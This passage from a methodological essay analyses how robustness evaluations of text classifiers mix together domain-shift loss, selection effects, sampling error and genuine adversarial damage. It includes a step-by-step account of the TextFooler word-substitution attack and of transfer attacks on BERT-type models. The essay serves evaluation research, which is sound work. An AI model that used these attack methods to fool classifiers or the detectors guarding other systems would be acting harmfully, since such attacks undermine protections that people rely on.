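Whatever the cause, standard remedies did not remove it. Fomin tried seven, including domain-adversarial training, several ways of reweighting the training prompts, and deleting the directions in the data that best identify the dataset. Their effects on the left-out-dataset results ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Deleting the dataset-identifying directions did the most harm, while deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. This is probably because some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps a probe identify attacks, so removing it makes the probe less accurate. Fomin notes that the remedies were not exhaustively tuned.

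If retraining won't remove the inflation, an evaluation can still measure it. Write $O'$ for accuracy on home-domain text from a collection that played no part in training, such as book reviews from a different website. The source drop then splits again:

$$O - U = (O - O') + (O' - U)$$

The first bracket is the loss from leaving the familiar collection, and the second is the further loss from leaving the domain. Fomin's results allow a rough version of this split for prompts. Leaving out one dataset lowered the AUC from 0.996 to 0.912. Leaving out a whole category of attack, so that no similar dataset remained in training, lowered it by another 2.8 points. About three quarters of the combined 11.2-point fall therefore came from the first step, when other datasets of the same category were still in the training data. The split varies by category. For directly harmful requests, accuracy was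 71.1% with one dataset left out and 44.6% with both left out, probably because the two datasets are similar and training on one had helped with the other.

The Amazon review experiment has no equivalent of $O'$. All its book reviews come from one benchmark, so the 13.5 points could include the loss of some accuracy that was specific to that benchmark.

### A rising home score can widen the drop

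Improving a model can make it look less robust. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, describes entries to a competition in which one task was to tell human-written solutions from AI-generated ones. All the training solutions were in mathematics, while 84% of the test set came from other subjects, mainly business. Adding seven measures of vocabulary to one classifier raised its score on held-out training-type data by 0.172, to 0.886, but raised its test score by only 0.009, to 0.690. (The scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes.)

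By subtraction, the source drop was about 3 points before the change (from 0.714 to 0.681) and about 20 points after it. A developer trying to keep the source drop small would have rejected the new features, although they slightly improved the classifier's test score. The paper's introduction also gives a validation score of 0.97 for a classifier of this type with a test score of 0.69, which would make the drop 28 points. The test score is the same to two decimal places for the 20-point and 28-point drops, so the difference between them comes from the reference score.

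Some of the features behind these in-domain scores could not have worked on data from other sources. The phrase "Final Answer", in the bold formatting used by one particular model, appeared in 93.6% of the training solutions that Condrey examined and in none of the test solutions. Relying on such a marker improves a classifier's accuracy on validation data from the same source as the training data, so validation doesn't reveal that the marker will be missing from the test data.

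Scores fell further on the competition's safety task. A fine-tuned multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.834 in validation but 0.448 on the test, where the texts were far shorter and came in more than 15 languages. One weaker method fell from 0.502 to 0.362, and another from 0.624 to 0.350. The paper's own results suggest that validation scores greatly overestimated test scores, but they don't support Condrey's claim that the model with the highest validation score had the lowest test score.

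### Contamination

A language model can also have an inflated reference score because it met the test questions and their answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Suppose the model has memorised a share $m$ of the test set, answers those items perfectly, and gets a share $a$ of the rest right. Its measured accuracy is

$$m + (1-m)a$$

which exceeds $a$ by $m(1-a)$. A model with a true accuracy of 70% that has memorised a fifth of the test set would score 76%. If it then scored 70% on an uncontaminated test set from another domain, the source drop would be 6 points with no loss from domain shift at all. The inflation is smaller for a model that is already accurate: at a true accuracy of 95%, the same amount of memorisation adds 1 point.

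Contamination of the other domain's test set has the opposite effect, raising unperturbed accuracy and hiding the shift. It can also enlarge the adversarial remainder, because a model that has memorised a review word for word may lose the benefit of that memorisation once an attacker edits the text, and the resulting drop in accuracy would count as damage from the attack. The Amazon reviews date from 2007 and are publicly available, so anyone repeating the experiment with a general-purpose language model has reason to check for contamination.

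### Without training data from the other domain

As Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, computing $T$ for the target drop requires labelled training data from the other domain, and developers who had plenty of it might simply train on it. The review experiment has no $T$ for DVD reviews because none of its three evaluated models was trained on them. The book model's source drop on DVDs is 23.4 points, but the main results do not show how much of that is due to DVD reviews being harder.

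For some purposes this doesn't matter. Someone deciding whether to use the book model on DVD reviews needs to know that it gets 64.6% of them right, and the reason for the errors matters less. Someone choosing between two existing models for DVD reviews can compare their unperturbed accuracies directly, with no reference score. A developer does need one to tell whether training on DVD reviews would help.

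We can put an upper limit on the target drop without measuring $T$. Since $T$ can't exceed 1, the drop can't exceed $1-U$, which is 35.4 points for the book model on DVDs and 25.5 on magazines. The magazine limit is fairly close to the measured drop of 21.5 points, but only because models trained on magazine reviews classify them almost perfectly.

Measuring unperturbed accuracy already requires some labelled text from the other domain, and a developer can also use that text to estimate $T$. With 400 labelled reviews, five-fold cross-validation would train a small model on 320 of them at a time and test it on the remaining 80. A model trained on so little data will usually score below the true $T$. If it still beats the model trained on the original domain, that model is probably losing accuracy to domain shift, and the gap between the two likely underestimates the loss. If it doesn't, the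 result is inconclusive.

Researchers can also take the in-domain difference from other studies. For the basic networks that Liu, Qiu and Huang trained separately on book and magazine reviews, the difference was −9.7 points. Subtracting that from the book model's source drop of 13.5 points gives an estimated target drop of 23.2, compared with the 21.5 calculated from the experiment's own magazine model. The agreement is encouraging, but this is a single case, and both studies drew on the same underlying collection of reviews. Domains that are hard for one type of model also may not be hard for another.

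When the other domain has no labels, even the drop from original accuracy has to be predicted. Naver Labs Europe's *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models* describes one method. For a few labelled domains, the developer measures the distance from the original domain and the accuracy the model loses, then fits a line through the results. The developer can then use the line to predict the loss in a new, unlabelled domain from its distance. Each model needs its own line, because shifts of the same size affect models differently. The predicted drop also has the same problem as a measured one, because both use original accuracy as the reference. A line fitted on domains that happen to be easy will tend to predict too small a loss for a hard domain at the same distance.

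## Unperturbed accuracy and whether it uses the same texts

The adversarial remainder, $U - A$, fairly measures the damage from editing only if $U$ and $A$ come from the same reviews. In the Amazon review experiment they don't, because Datta measured unperturbed accuracy on the full test set but attacked only the reviews that the surrogate had classified correctly. The book model's unperturbed accuracy of 0.745 was measured on about 400 magazine reviews, and its accuracy under attack of 0.395 on probably about 384. The surrogate misclassified the omitted reviews even though it had trained on magazines, so they may well be harder than average.

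### The matched baseline

The matched baseline is the evaluated model's accuracy on the unedited versions of exactly the texts that the attacker edited. Call it $M$. The total loss then has three parts:

$$O - A = (O - U) + (U - M) + (M - A)$$

The middle bracket is the effect of choosing which texts to attack, and it can be positive or negative. Datta could have measured $M$ just by running the book model on those 384 or so reviews before editing them. The paper doesn't report $M$, but the other accuracies limit it to a range.

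Let $s$ be the surrogate's accuracy on the other domain's test set, and $b$ the share of that set that both models classify correctly. Then $M = b/s$. The share $b$ can't be larger than $U$ or $s$. It also can't be very small, because the evaluated model can have earned at most $1-s$ of its correct answers on reviews that the surrogate missed. At least $U-(1-s)$ must therefore come from reviews that the surrogate got right. Dividing by $s$ gives

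$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{U-(1-s)}{s}\right) \le M \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{U}{s}\right)$$

Datta doesn't give the surrogates' accuracies but used the same LSTM design for surrogates and evaluated models in these results, so the original accuracies of the magazine (0.960), baby product (0.890) and book (0.880) models can stand in for $s$. The ranges below are calculated from Datta's scores and do not appear in the paper.

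| Evaluated model | Reviews attacked | Stand-in for $s$ | Unperturbed accuracy | Matched baseline | $U-A$ (points) | $M-A$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Magazine | 0.960 | 0.745 | 0.734 to 0.776 | 35.0 | 33.9 to 38.1 |
| Book | Baby | 0.890 | 0.726 | 0.692 to 0.816 | 32.8 | 29.4 to 41.8 |
| Magazine | Baby | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.633 to 0.756 | 33.0 | 29.0 to 41.3 |
| Magazine | Book | 0.880 | 0.739 | 0.703 to 0.840 | 35.8 | 32.2 to 45.9 |
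| Baby | Book | 0.880 | 0.624 | 0.573 to 0.709 | 25.9 | 20.8 to 34.4 |
| Baby | Magazine | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.651 to 0.693 | 26.4 | 25.0 to 29.2 |

The mismatch is too small to explain the whole drop in accuracy after the edits, which is still 20.8 points in the least favourable case. But it does matter for comparisons. The book model seems to lose slightly more accuracy to the attack on magazine reviews than on baby reviews (35.0 points against 32.8), though the ranges overlap so much that the true order could be the reverse.

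When neither cap applies, the width of the range is $(1-s)/s$, which depends only on the surrogate's accuracy, $s$. The range is 4.2 points wide if the surrogate is right 96% of the time and 12.4 points wide if it is right 89% of the time. There is no stand-in figure for the DVD surrogate's accuracy, but if that surrogate was right on more than about 61% of its test reviews, the book model must have lost some accuracy to the DVD edits.

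### Where in the range the baseline probably lies

If the two models made their errors independently, $M$ would equal $U$. If they tend to fail on the same reviews, $M$ is higher, because removing the surrogate's errors also removes a disproportionate number of the evaluated model's. The second case seems more likely, since both models will probably err on a sarcastic or mislabelled review.

There is some evidence for this from images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared the errors of sixteen image classifiers with the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce. For two models with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, the expected share of items that both get right or both get wrong is

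$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

and their measure of error consistency, Cohen's kappa, rescales the observed share so that 0 means chance overlap and 1 means perfect overlap:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The networks overlapped well above chance, and they agreed with one another more than people did on silhouettes, line drawings and images with conflicting texture and shape. But those networks all trained on the same image collection, while the book model and its magazine surrogate did not share training data.

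Kappa for the book model will be low, because two classifiers with very different accuracies can never have high error consistency, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that this is because their agreement can't exceed 1 minus the gap between their accuracies. Here the gap is 21.5 points, so agreement can be at most 0.785 and kappa at most about 0.22. The book model would reach these limits if it missed every review that the surrogate missed, which is also the case where the matched baseline reaches 0.776. Even a kappa of 0.2 would therefore be strong evidence of shared errors for this pair.

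If the errors overlap more than chance would predict, the magazine remainder is between 35.0 and 38.1 points, and the published comparison slightly understates the attack's effect.

### Attacking only what both models got right

Some experimenters avoid the problem by design. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), a study of image classifiers, tested transfer on 100 images that all five of its models classified correctly, because the researchers considered transfer less meaningful to study between models that can't classify the original. Under this rule the matched baseline is 1.0, and every error occurs after an edit. Datta's after-attack accuracies cover a wider set, so subtracting 0.395 from 1.0 would be wrong. To use 1.0 as the baseline, the after-attack accuracy would also have to be measured only on texts classified correctly before the attack.

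Excluding the reviews that the book model misclassified would narrow the result. By the bounds above, it misclassified between 22% and 27% of the magazine reviews that the surrogate got right, including those where unfamiliarity hurts most. The result would then cover only the attack's effect on other-domain text that the model classified correctly before the attack.

Screening also works less well for a language model that samples its answers at random. If the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the question has an 80% chance of passing the screen, but the model will still get it wrong on 20% of later runs, even if the text is unedited. The baseline therefore needs new answers rather than the ones used for screening.

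### Different denominators

Researchers often report an attack success rate instead of after-attack accuracy, and they calculate it in several ways. Three published definitions give three different figures for the book model on magazine reviews. For simplicity, these figures assume that the matched baseline equals 0.745 and that no edit turned a wrong answer into a right one.

| Definition | Calculation | Result |
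|---|---|---|
| Errors as a share of all edited texts | $1 - 0.395$ | 60.5% |
| New errors as a share of texts first classified correctly | $(0.745 - 0.395)/0.745$ | 47.0% |
| Fall in accuracy | $0.745 - 0.395$ | 35.0 points |

*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* use the first definition. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses the second to keep accuracy on clean text from confounding the result. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the third.

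The choice of definition can change which model looks more robust. If one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% under attack and another's from 70% to 50%, the first model makes fewer errors on the edited texts (40% against 50%) but loses a larger share of its correct answers (33% against 29%). The first definition is the most misleading under domain shift because it has the same flaw as the fooling rate.

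Edits can also correct errors, which the overall change in accuracy doesn't show. If the magazine edits had turned 5% of all the reviews from wrong to right, a 35-point fall would mean that 40% had gone from right to wrong, and the rate by the second definition would be 53.7%. Publishing the number of changes in each direction would let readers calculate this rate.

### Keeping only the attacks that worked

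Another common step is to discard edited texts that failed to fool the surrogate. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) attacked 1,000 test examples, took 500 of the edited texts that had fooled the first model, and measured how many of these also fooled other models. If an attack fools the surrogate on 300 of 1,000 texts, and the evaluated model misclassifies 150 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700, the evaluated model's error rate is 50% on the successes and 22% overall.

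The relevant figure depends on the attacker. A spammer with thousands of messages can test them on a surrogate and send only the ones that fool it, but Datta's physician, who wants a better rating for one patient, has to use that patient's history.

Filtering makes the choice of baseline more important. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a robustness benchmark from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. They generated word-level edits against three surrogate models, kept only those that fooled all three, and then filtered further for quality. The model ELECTRA scored 93.16 on ordinary GLUE and 41.69 on the adversarial version. The 51-point gap shows how much harder the adversarial benchmark is, but it isn't the average effect of an attack on a GLUE text. The texts that survived the filters may have been harder before anyone edited them, and the benchmark also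 contains examples that people wrote or built from templates.

Datta may also have filtered this way, since the paper's formal definition of an adversarial example requires the surrogate to make an error. The bounds on the matched baseline still hold if $s$ is redefined as the share of the test set left after all filtering. If nine in ten attacks on the magazine surrogate succeeded, that share would be 0.864, and the remainder could be anywhere from 31.0 to 46.7 points.

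It would also weaken the inference from scores below 0.5, which assumed that careless edits don't tend to favour the wrong class. If an experimenter garbles reviews at random and keeps only those that the surrogate then gets wrong, a second model that relies on the same words will be wrong on more than half of them, even though nobody searched for misleading words.

### Test sets filtered against one model

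The way test examples are selected can make a test unfair even when their text is unchanged. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted the filtering algorithm AFLite to make four language benchmarks harder. They partly trained an "adversary" model on the task, used its internal representations of the texts to train many simple classifiers, and removed the test examples that these classifiers usually got right. They did this with each of 18 models as the adversary, then tested fully trained versions of all 18 on the remaining examples.

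On MNLI, a benchmark in which a model chooses among three answers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none exceeded 45%. When the adversary and the evaluated model started from the same pretrained model, the evaluated model fell several places in the ranking in nearly every case and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary, partly because their scores had bunched together near chance.

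ANLI has a similar bias because people wrote its examples to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds that model was RoBERTa-large, which scored markedly below chance on both, while most other models scored about at chance. Phang and colleagues therefore advise against measuring the difficulty of such a test with the model it was written to fool, and recommend evaluating a wide range of models.

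The filter also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, so a low score on the filtered set may reflect ambiguous questions as well as weak models. An experimenter who filters other-domain text therefore has to measure the unperturbed accuracy $U$ on the filtered texts too. If $U$ came from the full set, the accuracy drop attributed to the attack would include the drop caused by the filter selecting harder texts.

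### Sampling error

Even with matched texts, accuracy on a few hundred reviews is only an estimate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar reviews, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of reviews. With 400 reviews that is 2.2 points for the book model's unperturbed accuracy on magazines and 2.4 points for its after-attack accuracy. A 35-point fall is far outside this error.

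Datta's claim that attacks from more similar domains are stronger relies on much smaller differences. The book model's after-attack accuracy was 0.395 for magazine reviews, 0.398 for baby reviews and 0.421 for DVD reviews. Datta ranks these categories in that order, from most to least similar to books. The first two accuracies differ by about one review. The gap between magazines and DVDs is 2.6 points with a standard error of 3.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 9 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, Datta would have needed about 5,600 test reviews per category, nearly three times as many as each category contains.

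The other two evaluated models don't provide enough evidence for the claim either. When domains are ranked by Datta's transfer losses, after-attack accuracy is lower for the closest domain than for the most distant one in all three cases, by 2.6, 3.8 and 1.5 points. If the three are treated as independent, the average difference is 2.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. This is in the direction Datta claims, but chance could easily produce a difference this large.

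The book model's remainder falls from 35.0 points on magazines to 22.5 on DVDs, but using the remainder to measure domain similarity biases the comparison with attack damage. If similarity is measured by $O-U$ and damage by $U-A$, then $U$ appears in both with opposite signs, so any error that raises $U$ makes the domain look closer and the attack look stronger by the same amount.

Underpowered comparisons are common in NLP. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that many standard test sets are too small to reliably detect the effects that papers claim.

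### Paired comparisons

The standard error of a difference can be smaller when both scores come from the same texts. For comparing two models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference on each question rather than subtracting two averages. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and taking the difference cancels that shared difficulty. The same reasoning applies to comparing one model's accuracy before and after an attack.

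Only the texts whose outcome changed matter. If $b_{-}$ reviews go from right to wrong and $b_{+}$ from wrong to right, the fall in accuracy is $(b_{-}-b_{+})/n$ and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b_{-}+b_{+}-\frac{(b_{-}-b_{+})^2}{n}}$$

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, checks whether $b_{-}$ and $b_{+}$ differ by more than would be expected if each change were equally likely to go either way. For example, if 160 of 400 reviews change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 35 points. The standard error is 2.9 points with pairing and 3.3 without it.

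The gain from pairing is modest here because so many answers changed, but it is larger for small effects. If a defence corrects 12 answers out of 400 and spoils 4, accuracy improves by 2 points with a paired standard error of 1.0. For a model with about 75% accuracy, the unpaired standard error would be 3.1, too large to distinguish the improvement from noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller when they use pairing and average over repeated answers.

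Pairing results by text helps when two models are evaluated on the same edited texts. It can't help rank magazines, baby products and DVDs by after-attack accuracy, because each domain's score comes from different reviews. For the same reason, it can't make the estimate of a single model's accuracy loss from domain shift more precise.

An experiment that edits each review several times also has to account for clustering. Five versions of each of 400 reviews should not be treated as 2,000 independent observations, since a review that is easy to corrupt in one way is probably easy to corrupt in others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which used paraphrased questions, resampled whole questions with all their paraphrases when estimating the error. *evalci* cites work in which the correct standard errors, which account for such clusters, were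 more than three times the naive ones.

### Repeated training runs

The errors above come from the choice of reviews. Training also introduces error, because two networks with the same design and data can differ if they start from different random weights. A single pair of models can't show how much of a result is due to those starting weights.

Yuan and colleagues found that, on a news dataset with one attack method, adversarial examples built on one LSTM fooled another LSTM 44.8% of the time on average, so edits that work on one model often fail on another of the same family. To make comparisons fairer, they trained two copies of each model with different starting weights, measured the transfer rate between the copies, and subtracted this base rate from the transfer rate of other attacks on that model. In their example, edits from a third model fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50%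 of the time, so A looks more vulnerable to them. But if A's base rate is 90% and B's is 60%, the attack falls 20 points short of the base rate for A and only 10 points short for B.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a more direct design. The experimenters trained two surrogate models that differed only in their random weights, built 10,000 adversarial examples on each, and tried them on 100 other models. Any difference in transfer between the two sets comes from those weights.

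Datta's results suggest that such choices matter more than the domain. In a separate table, Datta kept the evaluated model fixed and changed the design of the surrogate. The book model's accuracy on edited DVD reviews ranged from 0.335 with one type of surrogate to 0.477 with another. That is a spread of 14.2 points, compared with 2.6 across the three domains in the main table. A claim about domains therefore needs several surrogates per domain, although the 14.2-point spread isn't an estimate of run-to-run variation, because changing the design is a bigger change than restarting the training. Training more models won't remove the error from having only 400 reviews, so a good experiment needs more models and more reviews.

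### What the shift part mixes together

The shift part, $O-U$, can reflect changes in the texts, the class proportions and the relation between texts and labels, as well as the difference in difficulty between domains.

A change in class proportions can alter accuracy even if the model recognises each class as well as before. A classifier that gets 95% of positive reviews and 75% of negative ones right scores 85% on a balanced test set, but 91% when four in five reviews are positive. Datta's nominally balanced categories largely avoid this problem. Many real collections of reviews are mostly positive, which can hide a loss. Reporting accuracy separately for each class easily fixes this.

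The relation between text and label can change because a word implies a different judgment in a different domain, as "unpredictable" is praise for a play but a complaint about brakes, or because annotators follow different rules. If three-star reviews are labeled positive in one dataset and negative in another, a model trained on the first will lose accuracy on the second even when the reviews are identical.

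Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, provide a way to separate changed inputs from changed labelling. Let $P$ be the home domain and $Q$ the other domain. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected error on input $x$ under the home domain's labels, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected error under the other domain's. The two can only be compared on inputs that occur in both domains, so the method introduces a shared distribution, $S$, concentrated on inputs that are common in both. The increase in error, which equals $O-U$, is then

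$$O-U = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

In an invented example, 70% of book reviews use general language, with an error rate of 15%, and the other 30% discuss plots, with an error rate of 5%, so the overall error is 12%. Half of magazine reviews use the same general language, but some words have different meanings there, so the error is 20%. The other half complain about subscriptions, which are absent from the book model's training data, and the error is 31%. The overall error on magazines is 25.5%. Only general language occurs in both domains, so it makes up the whole of $S$. Losing the easy plot reviews adds $15-12=3$ points of error, changed meanings add $20-15=5$, and subscription complaints add $25.5-20=5.5$.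 The total of 13.5 points matches the book model's actual shift part on magazines, but nobody has split the actual figure this way.

Each term may need a different remedy. If familiar but hard inputs have become more common, giving them more weight in training may be enough. If the labels have changed, the developer may need newly labelled data or extra information about each case. If the inputs are new, the developer needs to collect more examples like them.

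Cai and colleagues estimate the terms by training a second classifier to tell which domain an input came from. With equal numbers of examples from each domain, they weight each home-domain example by the estimated probability that it came from the other domain, and each other-domain example by the estimated probability that it came from the home domain. Inputs that clearly belong to one domain get almost no weight, and the weighted averages estimate the model's error on $S$ under each set of labels.

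Researchers tested this method on a model that predicts employment from census data. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states and affects employment, and the method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and labels. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data overrepresented people aged 25 and under but still included older people. The method attributed the loss mainly to changed inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

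The method can also use the label in place of the input to measure the effect of changed class proportions. However, a classifier can probably tell book reviews from magazine reviews almost perfectly by their subject matter, which would leave very little overlap and make the estimates depend on a few odd reviews. For images, Cai and colleagues compared the model's internal features instead of raw pixels, and text would probably need something similar. The results would then depend on which features the experimenter picks. The last term also doesn't distinguish new inputs that are hard only for this model from those that would be hard for any model. Distinguishing them still requires a model trained in the other domain.

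### One other domain is one degree of shift

However well an experimenter splits $O-U$, testing on one other domain shows the effect of domain shift at only one distance from the training domain. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of distance with images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy images and tested them at ten levels of noise. The small networks that did best at the fourth level lost more than 10 points on average at the fifth.

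Two methods could also score nearly the same at one level and very differently at a later one. With a larger network, the best models from ordinary training averaged 97.4% at the fourth level, and the best from spectral decoupling averaged 97.8%. At the sixth level, they averaged 54.8% and 76.5%. Testing only the clean images and the fourth level would have made the two methods look equally robust.

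Unlike noise, review categories have no obvious scale. Magazines, baby products and DVDs probably differ from books in different ways, so the accuracy the book model loses to domain shift on each can't be used to predict its accuracy on kitchen appliances. Evaluators could create a graded series by sorting other-domain reviews into bands by the share of their words that never occur in the training data, then reporting unperturbed accuracy, the matched baseline and after-attack accuracy for each band.

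## After-attack accuracy and the random-edit control

Even on matched texts, the gap between the matched baseline, $M$, and after-attack accuracy, $A$, combines the drop caused by the attacker's choice of edits with the drop that any edits of the same kind would cause. Separating the two requires also measuring accuracy on randomly edited text.

### How an attack produces the score

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that later studies still use as a standard test. It is a direct attack that needs the evaluated model's probability for each class, but not its weights. For each text that the model classifies correctly, TextFooler works as follows:

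1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the probability of the correct label falls. If a deletion changes the answer, add the rise in the wrong label's probability. Rank the words by this score and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and list up to 50 near-synonyms, which are the nearest words in a space of word vectors, each with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.7.
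3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, or that change the meaning of the whole text too much according to a sentence-similarity model.
4. Try each remaining candidate on the evaluated model. If any of them changes the answer, keep the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and move on to the next word.

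If the program runs out of words to try, the attack has failed and the text still counts as correct. After-attack accuracy is therefore the share of texts that the model originally got right and that the program could not make it get wrong.

On 1,000 IMDB film reviews, TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, so it succeeded on 85% of the reviews the classifier had originally labeled correctly. It changed 6.1% of the words on average and queried the classifier 1,134 times per review.

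$M$ is an average over texts as they come, whereas a review counts as a failure in $A$ if the search finds even one version, among hundreds, that BERT misclassifies. The 13.6% therefore means that BERT misclassifies at least one similar version of most of these reviews, not that it would misclassify most lightly reworded reviews.

A below-chance score is also much less informative in a direct attack. In Datta's experiment, the book model's score of 0.395 suggested systematic reversal because the attacker had no access to that model's answers. TextFooler checks the target model's answer after each edit and keeps the edits that produce a wrong one, so it could drive accuracy towards zero even for a classifier whose answers were arbitrary.

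### Search budget and constraints

After-attack accuracy depends heavily on which edits the experimenter allows. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) ran the same searches with strict filters and with no filters, against a BERT model trained on short film reviews. A search that ranks words by deleting them, as TextFooler does, succeeded on 17.0% of reviews with the strict filters and on 99.8% without them. TextFooler's own filters fall in between, since the accuracies that Jin and colleagues report for the same collection imply a success rate of about 87%, though against a different BERT model. At these rates, the accuracy of a model that starts at 86% would fall to about 71% with the strict filters, 11.5% with TextFooler's filters and 0.2% with none.

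The strict filters required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one. At that threshold, words in the vocabulary have an average of 0.72 permitted replacements, so the attacker often has nothing to try. An after-attack accuracy of 71% is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Loosening the filters gives the attacker more options but raises the risk that an edit changes the correct answer.

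The number of queries also matters, because each extra query is another chance to find a failure. An adversarial remainder is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the filters, the edit limit and the number of queries.

### Direct and transferred attacks

Adversarial examples built on other models usually do less damage than a direct attack. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested the same kinds of model both ways. Direct TextFooler attacks on three conventional fine-tuned models succeeded on 99.3% to 100% of IMDB reviews. For the other test, the researchers attacked BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, kept the reviews on which the attack succeeded against all three, and ran the models under evaluation on the edited versions. Every fine-tuned model classified at least 85.9% of these examples correctly. One of the evaluated models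 was itself a BERT, although they had trained only its last layers on the task.

A developer who saw only the second result might think the models were fairly safe, even though an attacker with query access could make them misclassify nearly every review. Other fixed sets can be harder. In the same study, accuracy ranged from 29.8% to 65.6% on the sentiment part of Adversarial GLUE, whose builders selected examples that several models misclassified.

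*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) distinguishes an attacker who builds examples on the undefended model from one who can also attack the defence. A defence that does well against the first attacker may still fail against the second.

Fixed examples have an advantage, though, for splitting a loss into parts. Li and colleagues distinguish data-based evaluation, which reports ordinary accuracy on a set of texts, from method-based evaluation, which reports how well an attack works, and they put transferred attacks in the first group. With a transferred attack, $O$, $U$, $M$ and $A$ are all accuracies on fixed texts, so subtracting one from another makes sense. With a direct attack, $M - A$ subtracts something close to a worst case from an average, so its size depends partly on how long the search ran.

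Datta's 0.395 is the book model's accuracy on fixed texts. A direct attack on that model would very likely have reduced it further, so the 35-point remainder on magazine reviews is the damage done by an attacker without access to the model, not an upper limit.

### Adding a random-edit score

Let $R$ be the evaluated model's accuracy on the same texts after random edits. The remainder on matched texts then splits into two parts:

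$$M - A = (M - R) + (R - A)$$

$M - R$ is the random-edit loss, and $R - A$ is the further loss from choosing edits to mislead the model. In a transferred attack, the attacker uses the surrogate to choose the edits, so only $R - A$ should be called adversarial transfer.

The split is only fair if the random edits differ from the attack in how someone chose them and in nothing else:

- The control has to start from the same original texts and change the same number of words in each one. Matching the average number isn't enough, because a search that stops at the first success makes few edits to fragile texts and many to resistant ones.
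- The replacements have to come from the same candidate lists and pass the same filters. A control that draws from a cleaner list of synonyms will do too little damage and make the attacker's choices look more important than they are.
- Nobody may consult a model when making the random edits, or throw away the ones that turn out to be harmless.

Whether the control should edit the same positions as the attack depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. If it edits the same positions but picks the new words at random, $R - A$ measures the effect of the attack's choice of replacements. If it also picks the positions at random, $R - A$ includes the effect of finding the words that matter most.

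Datta's comparison has no such control, although adding one would have taken little extra work. Datta could have counted the edits in each attacked magazine review, made the same number of random substitutions from the same word list, and run the book model on the results. Averaging over, say, ten random versions of each review would have reduced the noise from any one draw.

If random edits only destroy information and the classes are balanced, random edits should not push accuracy below chance, as argued earlier. The random-edit loss on magazine reviews could therefore be anywhere from roughly zero to 24.5 of the 35.0 points.

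### What random edits cost in published experiments

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) come close to a matched control in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. They compared several attacks on sentiment classifiers, including two simple ones, RANDOM and PRIORITIZED. RANDOM replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. PRIORITIZED also uses WordNet but picks the synonym that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label. Both may change at most 20% of the words. The gap between them therefore mostly reflects the choice of synonym.

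The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies. IMDb consists of long film reviews and SST-2 of short extracts from reviews.

| Model and dataset | Unedited | RANDOM | PRIORITIZED | Random-edit loss (points) | Further loss from choosing (points) | Random-edit share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 93.4% | 87.3% | 41.5% | 6.1 | 45.8 | 12% |
| CNN, IMDb | 86.0% | 73.0% | 14.0% | 13.0 | 59.0 | 18% |
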